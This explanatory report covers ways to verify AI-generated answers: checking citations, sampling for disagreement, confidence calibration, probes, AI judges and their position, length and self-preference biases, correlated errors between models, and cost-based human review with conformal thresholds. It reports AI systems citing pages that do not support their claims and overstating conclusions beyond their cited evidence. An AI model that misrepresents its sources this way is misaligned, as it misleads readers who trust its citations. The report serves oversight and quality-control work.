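Many answers come with citations, which show where to look, but a real page may not support the claim, and one that does may be unreliable. If the shop's assistant links to last year's returns policy, the link works and the page matches the answer, but the customer still gets the wrong rule.

The easiest of these checks is whether a source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most of which have since been replaced. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page, which gave rates of 3% to 13%. Those rates can include real pages that the archive never saved.

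The rate seems to be lower in everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that 1–2% of the cited links were invented.

A short program can remove most dead links before anyone sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that requests each link and looks it up in the archive, so the models could replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. The tool could not classify 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. The method works only for links, so a reference to a court case or a printed article has to be looked up in a catalogue.

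### Does the page support the claim?

AI models are much better at citing working links to relevant pages than at citing pages that support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and used a language model to compare each cited page with the sentences it was meant to support. For the leading commercial models of early 2026, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cases in which the page supported the sentence ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers rarely open citations, and those who glance at a page and see the right topic could easily miss the problem.

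More searching made the models' citations less likely to support their claims. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls per report, 79% of its citations supported the text, but with 150 calls only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a long list of relevant sources is not evidence that they support the claims.

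A claim can fail a citation check without being false. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, and that other citations in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. At least 15–20% had no support in any page the researchers could find.

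When a citation doesn't support a claim, the assistant has often cited the wrong page for a claim that another page supports. This is a bigger problem for a reader who has only the link than for a program that can search all the retrieved pages. Claims without any support were less accurate. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

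### Is the page reliable?

A support test treats its source as correct, so it will accept a false claim if the cited page contains the same mistake. Even a good source can contradict itself. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for a film in a table but mentioned several in the text. A checker could accept or reject the same claim depending on which passage it retrieved.

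There is less evidence on reliability than on the other two questions. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a detector of AI-written text flagged about 16% of the pages cited by four AI search engines. An AI-written page may be accurate, and detectors make mistakes. But if a chatbot's error ends up on a web page and another assistant repeats it, citing that page, the false claim will pass a support test.

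Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rated 1,517 references that nine assistants gave in July 2025. They scored each reference out of 20 for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and objectivity combined. The averages ranged from 11.65 for Hunyuan-TurboS to 15.48 for ChatGPT and Claude. Qwen's references came second for authority but last for accuracy. Invented references may explain part of this. The researchers gave them the lowest mark for accuracy but judged their authority from details such as the stated publisher, so a made-up article in a famous journal can look authoritative.

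The search engine an assistant uses also limits which sources the assistant can cite. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results, and that neither appeared in Claude's. The sites that all the assistants cited tended to be more popular than the average site in their search results, but popularity is only a rough sign of reliability.

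### Bad splits and missing evidence

Language models rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misrepresented the answer and 13 made no sense on their own. But splitting can drop a condition. "Customers can exchange sale items if they are unworn" might become "Customers can exchange sale items", which is a broader claim. ElementCheck avoids some of these errors by checking simple sentences whole and splitting only complicated ones.

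The score also depends on how finely a checker splits an answer into claims. In the same answers, SAFE found 94 claims, VeriScore found 34, and a third checker, FastFact, found 17. In the original refund example, adding the trivial claim "The shop gives refunds" would raise precision from 50% to 60% without improving the answer.

Retrieval causes both kinds of error. If the search misses the right page, the checker rejects a true claim, and if it finds another shop's policy, the checker may accept a false one. Retrieving more text does not reliably fix this. Wang and colleagues tested a simplified version of ElementCheck that ran on GPT-4o mini and judged every sentence after a single search. With ten search results per sentence, it caught only 16% of unsupported sentences. With 20 results it caught 11%, and with passages from full web pages 9%, probably because the extra text was mostly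 irrelevant. It caught 52% when it rewrote the unresolved part of a sentence as a new claim and ran a second search for that, but it also wrongly rejected more supported sentences.

### Conclusions from several documents

Some claims draw on several documents and cannot be checked against a single passage. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined such claims in reports from seven AI systems. One report concluded that one technique for generating images looked more promising than another. In a paper it cited, people preferred the first technique's images, but a table in the same paper showed that technique scoring lower on a different test. A checker that retrieves only the favourable passage will accept the conclusion.

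To find such cases, the researchers search the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports a conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then rates how far the conclusion overstates the evidence as a whole. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 85% and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One cause may be that systems don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

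### What the answer leaves out

Every step of the pipeline starts from a claim in the answer, so the pipeline can't detect what the answer omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision. It describes how she lost her place in the line of succession but doesn't explain how she regained it and became queen.

Omissions can even improve the score. If the shop's assistant had written only "Refunds need a receipt", its precision would have been 100%. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a model's precision alongside how many facts it gives and how often it declines to answer.

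A program could also split the policy into claims and look for each one in the answer. But most answers should leave out most of the policy, so someone would have to decide which claims a particular customer needs. For example, a customer who never took the jacket out of its packaging doesn't need to be told that worn clothes can't be returned.

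## Using AI models to check AI output

Many outputs can't be tested or compared with a source, and some errors, such as omissions, take judgement to find. An organization that can't afford to have a person read every answer can use a language model instead, either by running the same model again to see whether the answer changes or by having a model grade the answer.

### Asking the same question again

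A model with no firm basis for an answer often gives a different one each time. Suppose someone asks the shop's assistant ten times how long refunds take, without giving it the policy. It answers 14 days six times, 30 days three times and 7 days once. This disagreement suggests the answers may be unreliable, and a checker can detect it without knowing the right answer.

An early method, SelfCheckGPT (2023), looked for contradictions between such samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the spread into a single number. Their program first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "14 days" and "two weeks" count as the same. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

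H = −Σ p ln p

For the refund answers, the entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if they all had the same meaning. The shop can hold back any answer whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

The program can group answers incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer. For long answers, the program must first split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions.

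Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In a test on models that are now long out of date, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer.

The main weakness is that ten identical wrong answers also give an entropy of 0. If the assistant has learned another shop's policy and answers "30 days" every time, its answers look as safe as ten correct ones. Farquhar and colleagues said that their method detects only arbitrary errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying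 errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, where it often rated wrong answers as safer than right ones.

Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but they made repeated errors about as often or slightly more often. As models improve, this method may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A model's answers to a question can mostly agree and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 samples per question from three models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer for 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was wrong 36% of the time when it did. Both models date from 2025 and were given no standard instruction to reason step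 by step, so the error rates are probably lower for current models.

### Measuring confidence

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples. Measuring the model's own confidence is cheaper still. A program can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, or ask the model whether its answer is true and look up the probability of the token "True". If the developer doesn't reveal these probabilities, the prompt can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

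A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the error is 10 points.

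Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. If 88% of the assistant's answers are right and it states "88%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use the number to pick out the wrong answers. The Brier score, a stricter measure, averages (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum being averaged, while a wrong answer at 30% adds 0.09. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

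In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five of 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.103 (lower is better), about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind Google's previous generation. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The scores may not carry over to questions about refunds, because the 200 test questions were unusual. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and another for the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

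Stated confidence also seems to be a weaker warning than disagreement between samples. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. For one small Llama model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while three ways of comparing samples scored 0.68 or 0.69. Ding compared the two signals on only 50 science questions and found that neither was clearly better.

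### Detectors trained on past errors

A model's internal state may contain more information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but the confidence percentages the models stated barely followed it. A probe is a small classifier that uses this kind of signal. It learns from labelled examples to predict which statements are false, based on the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. A probe needs only one run of the model, but it also needs access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give.

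Probes can work well on familiar material. In tests by Li and colleagues, a probe called SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on one model's tool calls but only 0.67 on its summaries. GPT-4o mini labelled the outputs as right or wrong, so some labels are probably mistaken. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on 12 models and found that most were close to guessing after flaws in how earlier datasets had been built were removed. SAPLMA was one of two methods that still worked. On the flawed data, a simple comparison of texts had scored almost perfectly without looking inside a model.

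Detectors tend to do worse on subjects they weren't trained on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it examined did no better than random on data unlike the method's training data. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also reports that detectors trained in one subject fail in others. When Tan and colleagues moved probes between trivia and school science, the AUROC on repeated errors fell by at most 0.12. This loss may be smaller because the two kinds of short question are fairly similar.

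Detectors transfer somewhat better to other models. The probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also worked on text from models that were not used in their training. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on GPT-4o mini's mistakes in mathematics. The detector performed well on Claude 3.5 Haiku but less well on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

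None of these models is current, and newer models may make subtler errors. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on descriptions of images. Gemini 3 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.5% for the older ShareGPT, but the stronger models' errors were harder to detect. A detector will therefore probably catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors than it caught in tests on older models.

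A general-purpose model can also look for false statements without special training. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged about 84% of cases correctly, and most other models between 50% and 70%. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) had models look for 346 false figures in the first stage of a report-writing pipeline. The share they found ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5. The paper estimates that Qwen3.5 would find only 60–65% of them in the finished report, so it helps to check figures before another model turns them into prose.

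### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Its prompt contains the customer's question, the assistant's answer and a rubric that lists what to look for and what each grade means. Under the shop's rubric, an answer might fail if it omits a condition relevant to the customer, or gives the refund time when the customer asked for the return deadline. A program that only compares claims with a source would miss both faults.

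The prompt can also include a reference, such as a correct answer that an employee wrote. The judge then only has to compare two texts. This works well for common customer questions, but someone has to write each reference and keep it up to date. Without a reference, the judge depends on what it learned in training, which may include the same wrong policy that caused the assistant's error.

A vague rubric leads to uneven grading. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing a judge model's grades with those of experts and revising its prompt before relying on the model. The paper also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

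The use of AI judges is growing quickly. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 7 studies of AI judges in medicine from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Developers use similar models to review code and approve agents' actions.

### Position, length and style

Some judges choose the better of two answers instead of grading one. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of twelve judges with those of human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The newest of the twelve, such as GPT-5, date from 2025.

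On average, only 65% of the AI judges' verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. In 15% of cases the judges picked the first answer in both orders, and in 4% they picked the second both times. Small models caused most of this inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its verdict 87% of the time and had no overall preference for either position. The problem doesn't arise when a judge grades a single answer. For comparisons, the usual remedy is to run each one in both orders and discard verdicts that change, which doubles the cost.

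The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the annotators did so in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap disappeared when the two answers were of similar length and grew to 9 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause.

Judges often favour answers from their own model family, perhaps because the style is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that this preference can be justified if the family's answers are better. Mikhailov and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each judge with the annotators and with unrelated judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with its own family's answers, the judge still favoured those answers by 5 to 11 points. The effect was smaller for safety than for naturalness and overall quality, which are more subjective.

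Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict does little to expose its mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the question or the answers. When a judge's verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations supported that verdict and only 2% supported the right one. An employee who reads only the explanation will usually find that it fits the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

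### Agreement with experts, and the price

The best AI judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, at least on some subjective tasks. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used just ten pairs of research reports to compare judgments of which report was better. The AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

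These results support using an AI judge in place of one more expert, but they don't show that its verdicts are correct. This is because the experts' judgments correlate with each other at 0.57, so if such questions have right answers, the experts must often be wrong.

Studies of legal text give mixed results. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 generated judgments, and the correlation between their scores and an AI judge's ranged from 0.45 on the facts to 0.77 on the verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found only fair agreement between older open models and one expert on 30 documents. The expert judged consistently, but the models often disagreed about the same document.

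The main argument for AI judges is cost. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour. Each comparison took about 12 minutes and so cost about $5, which covered five preferences and a written reason for each. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, spent about $270 to collect more than 20,000 answers from 67 models, or little more than a cent per answer. Leading models cost more than that average, and judging isn't the same task as answering, but the price difference is still very large. A shop can have an AI judge grade every answer before displaying it, while at $5 each it could pay people to read only a small sample.

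A judge also applies the same written rubric without tiring, but its verdicts can change with the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. When Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, the same judge came first with all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second judge may miss many of the same errors as the first, which limits how much it helps. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 4 wrong answers get past both. If the second judge catches only a quarter of the answers the first missed, 15 do. Testing each judge separately wouldn't reveal this overlap, because each would still miss 20 of the 100.

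Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With both shares at 20%, this is 4% + 16% × ρ. The paper measured ρ for probes on 15 open models and found averages of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. The models' own yes-or-no verdicts had similarly correlated errors. Putting these values into the formula gives the following:

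| Two judges that each miss 20% | ρ | Wrong answers both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4 |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.2 |
| Same family | 0.36 | 9.8 |
| Second catches a quarter of the first's misses | 0.69 | 15 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20 |

Choosing a judge from another family catches fewer than two extra errors in this example. If two judges from the same family each missed only 10% of errors, 4.2 errors would get past both, so the judges' accuracy matters more here than whether they come from different families. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their data, in which switching families changed the share of false claims that both models accepted by less than one percentage point.

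On three of the test's datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. This share should be lower for ordinary answers, because half the claims in the test were deliberately made false. For simple factual statements, the share was below 3%.

Other studies show how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the assistant marks it as correct. It also marks down right answers to questions it would have got wrong, so a judge weaker than the assistant will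 produce false rejects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the correlation between AI judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. With k judges and an average correlation φ, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), which comes to 2.18 for nine judges and φ = 0.391. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. The panel was more reliable when all nine judges agreed, at 90.9%, but nine independent judges who agreed would have been right almost every time.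 Many of the items were ambiguous, and the people had disagreed about them too.

Even large pools of models share errors. Chen found that all 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Voting among models can't produce the right answer if none of them has it. However, mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result, and 17 problems is a small number.

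Tan and colleagues offer the best evidence in favour of using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only cases in which both models were wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of questions that include those the second model got right. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no list of options, so the two models had more ways to differ.

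A second model can catch some of the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B detected that model's repeated errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a probe on a model of about 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to at most 0.85, and adding one on Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88.

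## Deciding which outputs a person should review

Automated checks miss some errors and employees can't read every answer, so the shop has to choose which answers a person reviews. It can make much of that choice by calculation.

### When a check pays

A check is worth its cost if, on average, it prevents a larger loss. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, d the probability that the check catches a wrong answer, L the loss from a wrong answer that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking one answer. Checking pays when

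p × d × L > c

Suppose it costs the shop $3 to have an employee check an answer, the employee catches 80% of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that gets through costs $100. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4.00, which is more than it costs. If 2% are wrong, it prevents an average loss of only $1.60, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 3.75%.

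As models improve, skipping more checks makes sense. But some errors remain, and a few can cost far more than the average. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors cost $10 each and the other costs $9,010, which also averages $100. At an error rate of 2%, a shop that gives 10,000 answers a day and checks none of them would expect two of the $9,010 losses every day. If the shop can tell which questions carry that risk, checking an answer to one of them prevents an average loss of $144, compared with 16 cents for any other answer.

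People can also ignore an output altogether. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works out when a reader should trust, verify or ignore a research paper. Suppose verification costs c and never misses an error, a correct paper is worth V, and relying on a wrong one does damage D. Verifying is then at least as good as trusting if the paper's probability of being correct is at most 1 − c/D, and at least as good as ignoring it if that probability is at least c/V. With c = $3, D = $100 and V = $20, the reader should verify papers that are between 15% and 97% likely to be correct. With the same D and V, verification would never be the best choice if it cost more than about $17.

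A more thorough check is worthwhile only if the extra loss it prevents exceeds its extra cost. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, each uncaught error costs $100, and a second reading raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 95% and the cost of checking from $3 to $4.50 per output. The second reading isn't worthwhile because it costs another $1.50 and prevents only another $0.75 in expected losses, even though the two readings together prevent $4.75, more than their total cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI agents. It adds that checking what one agent receives from another can't prevent the receiving agent's own mistakes, so even a perfect check is worth little if those cause most of the errors.

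Deeper checks tend to cost more. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that the first few minutes of checking reveal the obvious errors, while finding less obvious ones may take an independent recalculation or a specialist's opinion. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will increasingly limit the use of AI agents, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people check it.

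### One day's answers

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 are wrong. An automated check flags 70% of the wrong answers (350) and 4% of the correct ones (380), so employees review 730 answers. At three minutes each, this takes 36.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for reviewing everything. If the employees catch 80% of the flagged errors, they correct 280, and 220 wrong answers still reach customers.

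The table adds the costs from the earlier example, $3 per review and $100 per remaining error. It leaves out the cost of running the automated check, which is usually small.

| | No review | Review of flagged answers | Review of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people read | 0 | 730 | 10,000 |
| Hours of work | 0 | 36.5 | 500 |
| Wrong answers left | 500 | 220 | 100 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $2,190 | $30,000 |
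| Loss from remaining errors | $50,000 | $22,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $24,190 | $40,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers is cheapest because almost half of them are wrong, so each review prevents an average loss of $38. Only 1.6% of the other 9,270 answers are wrong, so reviewing one of them prevents an average loss of $1.29, which is less than the review costs.

Of the 220 remaining errors, 150 never reached an employee, so even perfect reviewers would miss them. The shop needs a better automated check to get below 150. If the check caught 80% of wrong answers instead of 70%, the same employees would work 2.5 hours longer and leave 180 errors. These totals assume that employees keep catching 80% of the errors they see, but reviewers tend to become less careful after approving many similar outputs.

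### Choosing a threshold

Many checks return a score, such as an AI judge's confidence or the disagreement between repeated samples. A company sets a threshold and sends every answer that scores worse to a human reviewer. A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors among the answers that go straight to customers, but it also reduces coverage, the share of answers that go out without review.

If the score accurately estimates the probability of error, the best rule is to have a person review every output that scores above a fixed cut-off. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. For the shop, the cut-off is the break-even rate of 3.75%. But confidence scores are rarely that accurate. The open models Kotte tested had average confidence between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another.

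The shop can instead set a target for the error rate among unreviewed answers. If a share p of all answers is wrong and the target is α, any method has to hold back at least this share of the answers:

(p − α) / (1 − α)

With 5% of answers wrong and a target of 1%, the minimum share to hold back is 4.04%, or 404 of the 10,000 answers. Reaching that minimum would take a score that held back only wrong answers. The shop's check flags 730 answers but misses the target because 380 of them are correct. On the dataset where the models were wrong 80% of the time, the minimum for a 10% target was 78% of the answers.

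In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much people would have to review to leave at most 1% of items wrong. The study covered six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. Ahuja set each review threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

When the AI tools had to cite a passage and state their confidence for each item, people had to review 49% of the items, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. When the tools also checked their own work, the review share fell to 44%, but the process took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and met the limit in 16 of 20 configurations. Ahuja treats this as a failure of self-checking, but a difference of one configuration is weak evidence.

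All output from tools that stated no confidence needed review, because Ahuja ranked items only by stated confidence. Another signal, such as disagreement between runs, might have let reviewers skip some items. A threshold also needs testing on new cases. In this study, for the tools that stated their confidence, a threshold chosen after seeing the errors would have put the review share at 40% instead of 49%.

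### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold in a way that provides a statistical guarantee. One of them, conformal risk control, works like this:

1. Employees mark a random sample of n past answers as right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, a program counts the wrong answers in the sample that would have gone out without review. Call this number k.
3. The program picks the most lenient threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target α.

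With 999 answers and a target of 2%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong ones. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is also wrong and gets through. On average, the probability that the next customer receives a wrong, unreviewed answer is at most 2%. This holds even if the score is poor, but people then have to review many more answers.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one stage of a system accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of the ten are wrong. That stage gives a wrong answer to 2% of all customers, including those whose answers went to a person, but 20% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The difference between these rates matters most when a system escalates nearly everything.

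Sun and colleagues' method divides an error budget among several models. A cheap model answers first and passes the questions it is unsure about to another model. Sun and colleagues report results for a budget of 45%, far more than a shop could tolerate. If no model was confident enough, the system returned the most confident answer anyway and didn't count errors in those answers against the budget. A shop using the method would do better to send those questions to an employee.

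Kotte uses a stricter guarantee, which limits the error rate among the accepted answers themselves and holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, the error rate among the n accepted answers in the sample, plus a safety margin, must not exceed the target. The margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, here 10%. With 1,000 accepted answers, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of 5%, the shop could therefore have at most 1.1% wrong answers in the sample. With 10,000 answers, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. Kotte tried this method and two refinements on 716 configurations. At strict targets they certified only 51, 72 and 80 of them, largely because the models were wrong more often than the targets allowed.

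Both guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the sample. If the shop takes its sample in spring and holds a big sale in November, the assistant will face many more questions about sale items, and the guarantees will no longer apply. Kotte applied existing thresholds to new datasets on which the models' error rates were above the target. The error rate among accepted answers then exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help in that test, but it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when questions changed gradually. The shop can make such adjustments only if it soon learns whether its answers were right.

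The same calibration can guide more than one decision. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses a single score to decide whether to show an answer, withhold it, regenerate it or escalate it. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes a cascade by Jung and colleagues in which an AI judge that isn't confident enough in a comparison passes it to the next. The cascade's guarantee limits how often the judges disagree with the majority of human raters, but that majority can be wrong.

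### Random audits

Employees who see only flagged answers never learn what the automated check misses. To find out, they have to read a random sample of the answers that passed.

Suppose the auditors read 100 of the 9,270 unflagged answers each day, which takes five hours. They would expect to find one or two wrong answers a day, and none about one day in five, so a single day's audit gives a poor estimate of the error rate. After 20 days they have read 2,000 answers, of which about 32 are wrong. The shop can then estimate that between 1.1% and 2.2% of unflagged answers are wrong. If the auditors miss 20% of errors, as the reviewers do, this estimate will be too low, so it is worth having them read more slowly or adding a second reader.

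Audits can also show that a threshold is out of date. If the error rate among unflagged answers rises after the sale begins, the audited answers are a fresh sample for setting a new threshold.

Spot checks work less well for approving one long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a set of documents in which half have no errors and half contain two false claims each. A reviewer checks some claims at random and accepts the document if all of them are right. The reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for an accepted document to have an 80% chance of being error-free. A 90% chance requires checking 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. A reviewer who always checks 10 claims therefore gets much less assurance about a long report than about a short one.

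### Escalation by stakes

A single threshold makes sense only if all errors cost about the same. Solving the cost condition for p gives c / (dL), the error probability above which review pays. With the shop's figures of c = $3 and d = 80%, it varies as follows:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Review pays if the error probability is above |
|---|---|
| $3 | never |
| $10 | 37.5% |
| $100 | 3.75% |
| $1,000 | 0.375% |
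| $10,000 | 0.0375% |

A company can hardly establish that an answer has less than a 0.0375% chance of being wrong, because even 10,000 labelled answers would contain only about four errors at that rate. For the most serious cases, it is safer to send every output of a certain kind to a person, whatever its score. The shop might do this with refunds above $1,000 and questions about whether a fabric could trigger an allergy. It can recognise both from the customer's request, without relying on the assistant to judge its own answer.

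The loss should include what the customer loses. A shop that counts only its own refunds and complaints will set its thresholds too leniently.

### How deployed systems divide the work

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on current practice. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, although not everyone answered every question.

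Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their systems, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. The 74% includes checks during development, so it doesn't show what share of live outputs people read.

Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, all those that used AI judges also used human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Pan and colleagues name two teams that work this way, one handling insurance claims and the other supporting cloud engineers, but don't report the confidence thresholds, the sample sizes or how many errors remain.

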